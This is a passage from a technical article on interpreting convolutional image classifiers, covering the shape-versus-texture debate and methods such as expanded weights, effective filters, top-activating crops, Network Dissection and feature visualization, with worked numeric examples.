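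The training images were at least part of the cause. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, it classified images by shape 81% of the time. Because the same architecture can learn to use shape or texture, results from a network trained on digits are weak evidence about one trained on photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. They point out that the texture images also contained colours and pieces of contour, and that texture had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network may prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend on shape in ordinary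 photographs.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. People kept 76% with the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts of an object. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62% with the finer grid, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this dependence.

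The comparison is fair only if the smoothing and the shuffling do similar damage. But Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They used simple image features to estimate how much harder each change made it to tell categories apart, then compared changes that did equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from bending the image, which distorts shape. This again supports the view that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, though blurring also weakens contours, and they replaced the shuffling with a different distortion.

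Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that even people had trouble recognizing many of the original conflict images, especially the textures. They made cleaner images that each show either a shape or a texture, from ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new ones. This suggests that the network can use either shape or texture when it is clear, but doesn't show which dominates in an ordinary photograph.

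Some of this disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so many bottles side by side count as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Rafegas and Vanrell use "shape" for any arrangement of light and dark that a filter matches. In that sense, a short curve or a tuft of fur also has a shape, and a texture bias wouldn't rule out readable filters.

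It is more doubtful that networks recognise whole objects by their shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues concluded from experiments with silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines that networks use some local shape features but not the overall shape. Burgert and colleagues' result with the 3 × 3 grid fits this, since rearranging large pieces did little harm to performance.

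In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly tested networks' sensitivity to overall arrangement. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, and counted a pair as correct only if a network recognized both. Training on images with altered textures greatly increased the preference for shape over texture but had little or no effect on this score. A network can thus favour shape in the conflict test without being much better at recognizing how the parts of an object fit together. These results give little reason to expect a photograph classifier's deepest decoded filters to look like whole objects, the way LeNet's look like whole digits.

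### Contours and textures in single units

All of these experiments measure a network's final answer, which could depend on a minority of its units. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, instead compared the activations of individual units in ResNet-50 on pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and on pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A unit that encodes shape should have similar activations for both images in a same-shape pair. They estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units in the last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture, and assigned the rest to neither.

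These figures are estimated from the layer's overall scores, not counted by identifying individual units. The method also gave 276 shape units for a version of the network whose receptive fields are at most 9 pixels wide, too small to cover the outline of most objects. The difference between the two networks is therefore more meaningful than the figure of 349.

Individual units can nevertheless be sensitive to contours. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied single units in an image classifier the way neuroscientists study neurons. Many units responded to a particular curvature of an object's boundary, wherever the boundary was in the receptive field. Some were nearly as selective as neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area in the primate brain. For some of these units, particularly in the middle layers, the photographs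 that activated them most also seemed consistent with a preference for boundaries.

The same layer may carry information about both shape and texture, at different activation strengths. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023), researchers generated textures from a network's activations and found that leaving out the strongest ones removed much of the structure. They concluded that strong responses mostly encode the structure of parts and weak ones mostly encode texture. If so, looking only at a unit's strongest responses could make it seem more specialized in shape than it is.

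For decoding, a unit that responds to one contour in one place is the easy case. Texture is harder because its details vary in position. Suppose that one first-layer unit has the filter [1, −1, 1, −1], which detects fine stripes, and another has the opposite filter, [−1, 1, −1, 1]. A second-layer unit with a weight of 1 on each, after a ReLU, responds equally to stripes that start with a bright pixel and stripes that start with a dark one. It is a good detector of striped texture, but its decoded filter is

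[1, −1, 1, −1] + [−1, 1, −1, 1] = [0, 0, 0, 0].

The picture would be blank. It would also be blank for a unit that detects an edge regardless of which side is brighter, so the projection can fail for contours too. Such units are less useful in a network trained on MNIST, where the strokes are always brighter than the background.

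## Combining weights across layers when the network is not linear

Ignoring ReLUs, as the decoding algorithm does, is riskier in InceptionV1 than in LeNet because InceptionV1 applies one after every convolutional layer. Voss and colleagues still used the same kind of calculation on InceptionV1, but they mostly described a unit in terms of the units one or two layers below it rather than the pixels.

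### Labelling the weights of a hidden unit

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing both channels leaves a two-dimensional slice, which can be drawn as a small grid with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.

Voss and colleagues show what the units at both ends detect by putting a feature visualization of each one next to the grid. For the corner detector described earlier, one slice would have a picture of a vertical edge beside it and the other a picture of a horizontal edge.

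A unit usually has too many slices to show them all, so the method displays only the few whose input channels have the largest weights. It needs no photographs, but it depends on the labels. A single picture of an input unit will mislead if that unit responds to several unrelated patterns.

One can also divide the filter by position. At each position, the filter has one weight per input channel, and feature visualization can produce an image that activates that combination of units. For a car detector in InceptionV1, the images show windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. The images give a compact overview, but the method doesn't work well where a single position responds to several very different things.

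### Reducing hundreds of channels to a few

Many of a unit's input channels do similar jobs, and a factorization can group them. Write the filter as a table W, with a row for each position and a column for each input channel, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

W ≈ SC.

Each row of C is a factor, meaning a fixed mixture of input channels. The matching column of S contains that factor's weight at each position. Voss and colleagues recommend one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), in which the numbers in C must be zero or positive but those in S can have either sign.

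Take a filter with three positions and four input units, two of which detect fine texture and two smooth areas:

```
          fine 1   fine 2   smooth 1   smooth 2
left         2        1        -2         -1
middle       0        0         0          0
right       -2       -1         2          1
```

If signs are unrestricted, a single factor describes this table exactly. It is the mixture (2, 1, −2, −1), with position weights of 1, 0 and −1. But this mixture contains negative amounts of the smooth-area units, and a ReLU never outputs a negative activation. The simplest solution with non-negative mixtures has two factors. One is (2, 1, 0, 0), with position weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the other is (0, 0, 2, 1), with position weights of −1, 0 and 1. The unit responds to fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right.

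*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen such units in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1. They respond, for example, where the latticework of a microphone meets a blurred background. NMF on the weights of six of these detectors produced one factor for high frequencies (fine texture) and one for low frequencies. The five largest entries ranged from 0.55 to 0.93 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.34 to 0.44 in the low-frequency factor, so no single input unit dominated either factor.

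Tests on synthetic textures also supported the interpretation. Each factor responded to the expected frequencies, and the orientation of the texture had little effect on the response. AlexNet and two newer networks had similar pairs of factors.

One input that doesn't fit is unit 181 of the third layer, conv2d2. It detects a contrast between two textures, but one of the detectors uses it like another fine-texture detector.

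For a quick and easy first look at many units, Voss and colleagues suggest reducing the channels to three factors and displaying them as red, green and blue. In some networks, this reveals horizontal bands in the weights of the last layers.

Factors have drawbacks too. A factor can mix unrelated things, just as a unit can. The network applies its ReLUs to units, not factors, so a factor is harder to follow through the next step. If every unit has its own factors, one has to translate them back into units to understand how the parts of the network fit together.

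### Expanded weights

The layer directly below a unit isn't always the most helpful one to look at. InceptionV1, for instance, has narrow bottleneck layers whose units are often hard to interpret, so it makes sense to skip them. Expanded weights connect a unit to a layer further down.

Suppose a unit has a weight vⱼ on each unit j in the layer below, and unit j has a weight wⱼₖ on each unit k in the layer below that. If one ignores the ReLU in between, the expanded weight from k to the upper unit is

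eₖ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼₖ.

Each term is the product of the weights along one path from k to the upper unit, and the sum runs over all such paths. In a convolutional network, one also has to track positions, as in the decoded filters. Rafegas and Vanrell's substitution is the same calculation continued down to the pixels.

Voss and colleagues don't multiply the weights explicitly. They use gradients, which deep-learning software already computes for training:

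1. Replace every non-linear step between the two layers with a linear one. A ReLU becomes a step that does nothing, and max pooling can become average pooling.
2. Choose a unit in the upper layer and one position in its output.
3. Compute the gradient of its output with respect to all the activations of the lower layer.
4. Display the result like an ordinary filter, or factor it first.

The gradient measures the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. In a linear function, these rates are the weights. The one-dimensional example in the previous section had the output a + b − 2c, so its gradient is (1, 1, −2), the same as the decoded filter. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so it doesn't matter which image is in the network during step 3.

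This makes the idea practical for a large network, because the software handles branches and how the weights are stored, and one gradient calculation gives all of a unit's expanded weights. The expansion can also stop at any layer, so it may skip only one or two ReLUs, whereas a decoded filter has to skip every ReLU between the unit and the image.

Expanded weights help explain unit 208 of mixed3b, the fifth layer. The five units with the strongest weights to it are all detectors in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour, but this alone doesn't explain how unit 208 works. The expanded weights from conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

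For example, suppose two black-and-white detectors have weights (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) on two colour units, and the upper unit has a weight of 1 on each detector. The expanded weights are then (−3, −3), so both colours lower the response.

Ignoring the ReLUs is safer in this case. If every path from an input to a unit has the same sign, switching some of the paths off can weaken the input's effect but never reverse it. The expanded weights therefore give the right direction for the effect, though they may give the wrong size, since a black-and-white detector that is already at zero can't fall any further.

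### When the weights cancel

Paths with opposite signs are a different matter. Consider a unit that adds up two others:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

For a = 3 and b = 1, the first term is 2 and the second is ReLU(−2) = 0, so the sum is 2. For a = 1 and b = 3, the sum is also 2. The unit computes the absolute difference between a and b.

Without the ReLUs, the sum is (a − b) + (b − a), which is always 0. The expanded weight of a is 1 − 1 = 0, and that of b is −1 + 1 = 0. These weights imply that neither input has any effect on the unit, but with the ReLUs in place, the unit's output depends entirely on a and b.

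A formula that Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, give for the ReLU makes it clear what goes missing:

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|) / 2.

Let x = a − b, and let the upper unit have the weights v₁ and v₂ on its two inputs. Its actual response is

v₁ ReLU(x) + v₂ ReLU(−x) = ½(v₁ − v₂)x + ½(v₁ + v₂)|x|,

while the version without ReLUs gives (v₁ − v₂)x. The second term, which doesn't depend on the sign of x, has disappeared. Here are three choices of weights:

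| v₁ | v₂ | Actual response at x = 2 | Without ReLUs | Actual response at x = −2 | Without ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −4 |

The middle row may be the most worrying, because its error is harder to notice than a blank result. The expanded weights, 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, look like those of an ordinary detector for cases where a is larger, but the actual unit also responds when b is larger. In the last row, the expanded weights have the right signs but are twice as large as they should be.

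The error can grow quickly with depth. Frija-Altarac and Toews show that the filter [1, −1], followed by a ReLU, turns a single bright pixel into another single bright pixel. After four such layers, a unit that sees five input pixels outputs 1 if only the first pixel is bright, and 0 if only one of the others is. Its expanded weights are 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, so the largest weight is on the middle pixel, which has no effect on its own.

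InceptionV1 has units that behave like the absolute difference. Unit 345 of mixed3b, for example, detects vertical boundaries between objects. Its inputs include the high-low frequency detectors, and a change across a vertical line in either direction strongly excites it. Fine texture on one side excites each of these detectors, and fine texture on the other side inhibits it. When detectors for both directions feed into the same unit, the weights from two layers back cancel. Voss and colleagues show this for unit 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the individual detectors but has expanded weights to unit 345 that are close to zero. Fine texture still excites or inhibits unit 345, depending on what is on the other side of the boundary.

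Cancellation is also why the decoded filter was blank for the striped-texture detector in the previous section. It is probably common. Some units in InceptionV1's second layer combine opposite Gabor filters to detect edges regardless of which side is dark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest total weights from the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of them help to detect boundaries. Factoring the weights doesn't solve the problem, because a basic factorization puts the detectors for both directions into one factor.

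### Every input has its own effective filter

For a given image, one can note which units are on (above zero), delete the ones that are off, and multiply the remaining weights. The result is the unit's effective filter, which is exact for that image apart from a constant.

For two layers, the formula is

A = V D W,

where W contains the weights of the lower layer and V those of the upper one. D is a diagonal table with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. In the absolute-difference example, only the first unit is on when a = 3 and b = 1, and the effective filter is (1, −1). When b is larger, it is (−1, 1).

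Expanded weights correspond to a D with a 1 for every unit. They would be the correct effective filter for an image that switched on every intermediate unit, but such an image may not exist. No such image exists in the example, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive.

Small changes to an input leave the same units on, so the effective filter stays the same over a region of inputs. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) uses the term "activation pattern" for the list of which units are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear calculation plus a constant. Twenty ReLUs allow about a million patterns, though some may never occur.

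Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, displayed effective filters for networks that remove noise from photographs. They wrote the output for an image y as

f(y) = A_y y + b_y,

where both the weights A_y and the constant b_y depend on the image. Each row of A_y is a filter that produces one pixel of the output. In a uniform area, the filter averaged over many neighbouring pixels. Near an edge, it averaged along the edge without blurring across it, and with more noise it became wider. A single fixed filter couldn't do all this.

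Mohan and colleagues removed all the biases from these networks, so b_y is zero and the filter times the image equals the output exactly. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) extends this way of reading filters to transformers, using a wrapper that removes the constant in a similar way. InceptionV1 has biases. For a unit that computes ReLU(a − 1), the effective filter at a = 3 is 1. Multiplying the filter by a gives 3, but the activation is 2. In such a network, the effective filter describes how the activation changes but doesn't fully account for its size.

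In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that neighbouring regions should have similar filters, because two regions that share a border differ in the state of just one unit, unless that unit has unusually large weights. If neighbouring filters were completely different, interpreting regions one at a time would be hopeless. In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found that borders are slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network didn't show this difference.

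Black and colleagues also found directions in activation space that kept one meaning across many regions, which suggests that linear descriptions have some use. But they have limits even when the direction of the activations stays the same. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They were unsure whether the added accuracy of describing the network region by region justifies giving up weights that apply everywhere.

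### Using gradients to recover what cancelled

Voss and colleagues mention three ways to deal with cancellation, but only briefly, and leave them for later work.

The simplest method is to keep the ReLUs and compute the gradient of the unit's pre-ReLU activation at a chosen image, which gives the effective filter for that image. (After the unit's own ReLU, the gradient would be zero whenever the unit is off.) For boundary detector 345, a photograph with a sharp object to the left of a blurred background should produce positive weights for fine texture on the left and negative weights for it on the right. The mirror image should produce roughly the opposite.

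The effective filter is accurate only near the chosen image. At a = 3 and b = 1, the absolute-difference unit has the effective filter (1, −1), so raising b lowers the response at first. If b rises to 7, the filter gives 3 − 7 = −4, but the unit outputs 4. Someone who used a single photograph could therefore wrongly conclude that this boundary detector depends on the direction of the change. The gradient also omits paths through units that are off.

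Another option is to find the largest gradient between two units over all possible inputs. For the absolute difference, the largest gradient with respect to a is 1 and the smallest is −1, so a can both excite and inhibit the unit.

Adding up only the positive paths gives an upper limit on the gradient from the weights alone, but this limit may be unreachable. The unit ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) has two positive paths from a, each with a strength of 1, but only one is ever active, so the gradient is never 2. Finding the true maximum requires a search over inputs. A search over all possible inputs needs no dataset, but it may find an image that would never occur. Restricting the search to photographs makes the answer depend on which photographs one has. In either case, the maximum doesn't measure how often the connection matters.

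The third approach is to compute the gradient at many images and factor the results. Four inputs are enough to see why this helps:

| a | b | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 5 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| 1 | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| 0 | 2 | (−1, 1) |

The average gradient is (0, 0), so averaging would hide the connection again. A factorization that describes each image as a non-negative mixture of cases gives two cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For a boundary detector, these would be the two directions in which the texture can change. The analyst has to choose how many cases to allow, and a case that is rare in the dataset may not get its own factor.

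*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander et al., 2026) uses a related method that measures how much each unit contributes to a network's final output. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that a channel's positive and negative contributions tend to be large or small together. Adding the two over the whole image would hide much of what such a channel does. In later layers, the two were less closely related.

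Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure each path's contribution separately. They move in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and add up each path's effect along the way. The contributions of all paths together equal the total change in the output. In the absolute-difference example, when the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the path from a through the first unit contributes 3, and the path from b through the same unit contributes −1. The total is 2, which matches the change in the output.

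Liu and colleagues applied this to a unit in a small network trained on MNIST. The unit was active for images of the digit 3 but had almost no effect on the network's output for "3". It had 16,384 paths to that output, and the strong positive ones nearly cancelled the strong negative ones. Listing every path is impossible in larger networks, so they also developed a search that finds the strongest ones. It worked on a fully connected network with about 10²⁸ paths.

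The result depends on the baseline as well as the input. With a baseline of (1, 3) instead of (0, 0), the input (3, 1) gives two paths with a contribution of 1 and two with −1. These sum to zero because the output is 2 at both the baseline and the input.

All of these remedies except a search over every possible input require choosing images, so they lose the main advantage of reading weights, which is that the result doesn't depend on a dataset. Unlike top-activating images, they still show which earlier units raised or lowered the response. But they can miss an earlier unit that matters only in a type of image missing from the dataset.

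### The long tail of small weights

Even where cancellation isn't a problem, a weight diagram is usually incomplete. Voss and colleagues generally looked at only the largest weights, because there were too many small ones to examine. They said they didn't know how much the small weights matter.

Small weights could together contribute a lot to a unit's response. A unit might have 10 weights of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.05. If all the inputs have an activation of 1, the large weights contribute 5 and the small ones 25. If the inputs instead vary independently and by the same amount, the large weights account for two thirds of the variance in the response and the small ones for one third. How much the small weights matter therefore depends on which inputs tend to be active together, and we can't determine that from the weights alone.

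Superposition is one reason to expect small weights to matter in combination. Suppose a feature is spread over 25 units, each with an activation of 0.2 when the feature is present. A higher unit with a weight of 0.1 on each of them receives 25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. That is as much as it would get from a single unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5, but none of the 25 weights would stand out in a diagram.

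There is some evidence for such spreading in InceptionV1. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. At least some units that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to help represent interpretable features. Leaving out a unit's weights because nobody can interpret the unit may therefore remove part of a meaningful connection.

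A large weight isn't always meaningful. *Circuit Insights* (2025) looked at connections between features in a language model. One feature responded to insects that live on plants, but one of its largest weights connected it to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Filtering out such connections required a separate validation step. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The same could happen in an image classifier, so a cut-off based on size may keep some irrelevant weights and discard useful ones.

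Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few non-zero weights would be easier to understand. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, and found small circuits whose connections were straightforward to interpret. The sparsity made the models less capable, although larger models offered a better balance between capability and interpretability. Training this way avoids the long tail of small weights in a new network, but doesn't show what the small weights do in an existing one like InceptionV1.

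For an existing network, one can set the small weights to zero and measure how much the unit's activations change on a set of images. A more demanding check is to write new weights by hand, based on one's understanding of the old ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

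## Collecting the images that activate a unit most

Collecting top-activating images works the same way in every layer. Because this method runs the actual network, it doesn't have to ignore ReLUs or approximate pooling, and the activations it records are exact.

### From a dataset to a set of crops

The procedure is:

1. Choose a dataset and preprocess its images in the same way as for training.
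2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Reduce these activations to one number per image, either the highest or the average.
4. Sort the images by this number and keep the top few.
5. If step 3 used the highest activation, crop each image to the receptive field of the position where it occurred.

Step 3 can change the ranking. Suppose that a unit has these activations at four positions in two images:

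```
image A     image B
 9   0       3   3
 0   0       3   3
```

Image A has the higher peak activation, 9 against 3, but image B has the higher average, 3 against 2.25. Ranking images by average favours patterns that fill the image, such as textures, while ranking by peak favours patterns that occur in one spot.

Cropping removes everything that can't have affected the activation. In VGG-M, the crops for the five convolutional layers are 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide. In the last three layers, moving one position to the right in the layer's output moves the crop 16 pixels to the right in the image. An average over all positions has no single location to crop around, so one usually has to show the whole image and let the viewer find the relevant part.

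The number of images matters because a single image fits many interpretations. A unit activated by a photograph of a dog on grass could be responding to fur, a snout or grass. Nine images is a common choice. Taking only one crop from each photograph is best, since the strongest activations may come from overlapping patches of a single photograph. The very top images can also be unusually alike. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, instead drew nine images at random from each unit's top 150.

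Some researchers also show the images that activate a unit least, which can reveal an encoded absence, a pattern whose presence lowers the activation. For this, one should record the values before the ReLU, because a large share of the dataset may be tied at zero after it. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), one AlexNet unit had an activation of exactly 0 for almost 600,000 of about 720,000 images.

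### Averaging the crops

The Neuron Feature, which Rafegas and Vanrell later introduced with two colleagues, is a weighted average of a unit's top crops:

NF = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ, with wⱼ = aⱼ / a_max.

Here Iⱼ is the j-th crop, aⱼ is its activation, and a_max is the unit's highest activation for any image. Rafegas and colleagues used at most 100 crops per unit and only those whose activation was at least 70% of a_max.

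For example, take three crops of four pixels each, with activations of 10, 9 and 8:

```
crop            activation   weight
0   1   0   0       10         1
0   1   0   0        9         0.9
0   0   1   0        8         0.8
```

The weighted sum is (0, 1.9, 0.8, 0), and dividing by 3 gives about (0, 0.63, 0.27, 0). The bright spot is mostly in the second position and partly in the third. Because all the weights are between 0.7 and 1, the Neuron Feature is close to an ordinary average.

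In VGG-M's first layer, the Neuron Features showed edges in different directions and colours. Those in the second layer showed textures, blobs, bars and curves. In deeper layers, some showed dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers. Other units gave only a blur. Rafegas and colleagues found that the more the crops varied, the blurrier their average was.

They speculated that a blurred unit might be part of a distributed code, in which several units together represent an object. But a unit that detects a single kind of object in many poses would also produce a blur, as would a unit that detects an edge regardless of which side is brighter. If half of that unit's crops are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), the average is a uniform grey. The decoded filter of such a unit is blank for a similar reason, but with the Neuron Feature one can look at the individual crops and see both kinds of edge.

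Rafegas and colleagues also used the crops to measure two properties of each unit. The first, colour selectivity, depends on how far the colours in the Neuron Feature are from grey. By this measure, about 40% of units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in deeper layers.

The second is class selectivity, which they define as

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of crops and M is the number of different classes they come from. If all 100 crops show the same class, γ is 1. If they come from 40 classes, it is about 0.6. More than half of the units in the fifth layer scored above 0.6.

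A high score doesn't mean the unit responds to most images of a class. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the dataset had 1,241 images of monarchs, and the unit's activation was 0 for 72 of them.

### How the inventors compared the methods

Rafegas and colleagues rated the existing ways to visualize units on three criteria. Some of their ratings were:

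| Method | Independent of a specific image | Realistic appearance | Can characterize several properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting weights into the image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top image regions, or deconvolutional projections of them | No | Yes | No |
| Feature visualization | Yes | Usually no | In some versions |
| Neuron Feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Neuron Feature is the only method with three favourable ratings, but its inventors assigned the ratings and didn't base them on an experiment. The "independent" rating is also generous because, unlike projected weights, a Neuron Feature depends on the dataset that supplies the 100 crops, though not on any one image.

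The rating for several properties seems to reflect the two selectivity measures. Class selectivity requires labelled images, but colour selectivity is a calculation on a picture, so one could also apply it to a decoded filter. Rafegas and colleagues did not compare decoded filters and Neuron Features for the same units, so the table doesn't show which describes a unit better.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

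A crop shows everything in the receptive field, including parts that had no effect on the unit. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network helps to separate the two. For one activation in one image, it works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network. At each max-pooling step, record which position supplied the maximum.
2. Set all activations in the unit's layer to zero except the one of interest.
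3. Go down through the layers. At a pooling layer, return each value to the recorded position and put zeros elsewhere. At a convolutional layer, replace negative values with zero, then replace each remaining value with a copy of the filter multiplied by it, and add up the copies.
4. Stop at the pixels.

The small pooling network from the section on decoded filters shows what this achieves. Its first-layer filter is [1, −1], now followed by a ReLU. Max pooling keeps the larger of each pair of activations, and the second-layer filter is [1, 2]. For an image with the pixels (3, 1, 1, 4, 0), the calculation on the way up is:

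```
pixels            3   1   1   4   0
first layer         2   0   0   4
max pooling           2       4
second layer             10
```

The maxima came from the first and fourth positions. On the way down, the activation of 10 becomes:

```
second layer             10
pooled values         10      20
first layer        10   0   0   20
pixels          10  -10   0   20  -20
```

The result has the shape [1, −1, 0, 2, −2], one of the four sharp patterns that the decoded filter blurs together. It is valid only for images whose maxima are in the same places.

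Step 3 also removes some information about what lowered the activation. If the unit has a negative weight on a lower unit, the value sent back to that lower unit is negative, and the algorithm sets it to zero. The projection therefore tends to show only what raised the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus describe a fifth-layer unit whose top crops seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Someone looking only at the crops would probably have focused on the foreground objects.

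They also checked the projections by covering different parts of an image with a grey square. When the square covered the structure shown in the projection, the unit's activity fell sharply. This is good evidence that the structure mattered, although they illustrated the effect with only three images.

### Matching units with labelled concepts

Looking at crops takes time, and two people may describe the same crops differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison in *Network Dissection* using Broden, a dataset in which people have marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

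For each unit, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed. It enlarges the unit's output to the size of the image and marks every region above this threshold. It then compares the marked regions with those for each concept:

score = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either).

If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the method uses the one with the highest score.

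This threshold is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 100 pixels across the dataset, the regions labelled "dog" cover 400, and the two overlap in 40. The score is 40 / (100 + 400 − 40), or about 0.09. The unit would count as a dog detector even though 60% of its strongly activated area shows something else and 90% of the dog area doesn't activate it strongly.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether labels described the image patches that most activated units in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels come from the Broden dataset, which has few suitable labels for simple patterns, and a unit can't score well if its pattern has no label there.

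Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether individual units are worth interpreting. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is evidence that single units are more meaningful than random mixtures, though carefully chosen mixtures may be even more meaningful.

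### Generating images instead of finding them

Top-activating photographs contain many things that merely occur together. A unit that detects dogs' eyes will also have snouts, ears and fur in its top images. Feature visualization is meant to avoid this by building an image that contains only what activates the unit. Starting from random noise, the algorithm repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where x is the image, a is the unit's activation, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

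For a first-layer unit, the gradient ∂a/∂x is the filter itself. Each step adds a faint copy of the filter, so the image gradually resembles it more. For a deeper unit, each step adds the effective filter for the current image, and this filter changes as ReLUs switch on and off.

Optimizing an image's pixels directly to activate a unit usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe two common remedies. The algorithm can adjust the strengths of smooth waves that add up to the image, rather than single pixels. It can also shift, scale or rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Both remedies make the images clearer, but the images then reflect the chosen constraints as well as the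 unit.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images from a hidden unit's top-activating dataset patches instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It records the activations that these patches produce in earlier layers, giving more weight to those relevant to the unit, and then generates an image whose activations in those layers have a similar distribution. The images have fewer repetitive patterns than those from older methods. But because the method imitates the top patches, it is unlikely to reveal a pattern that is missing from them.

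### How well people can predict activations

If a set of images explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units from many layers of InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

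The ten participants were correct 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualizations. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance.

A second experiment with 23 participants varied the display. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Units chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

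The test was deliberately easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. Using photographs as test images may also have favoured photographs as examples. Borowski and colleagues reasonably answer that people mostly want to understand how units respond to natural images. Their result doesn't rule out that synthetic images give a better idea of how a unit would respond to unusual images.

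### Predicting the effect of a change

People can pick the right photograph without knowing which part of it activates the unit. If all the examples show dogs, choosing the photograph with a dog works whether the unit detects eyes, fur or whole animals.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different place. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

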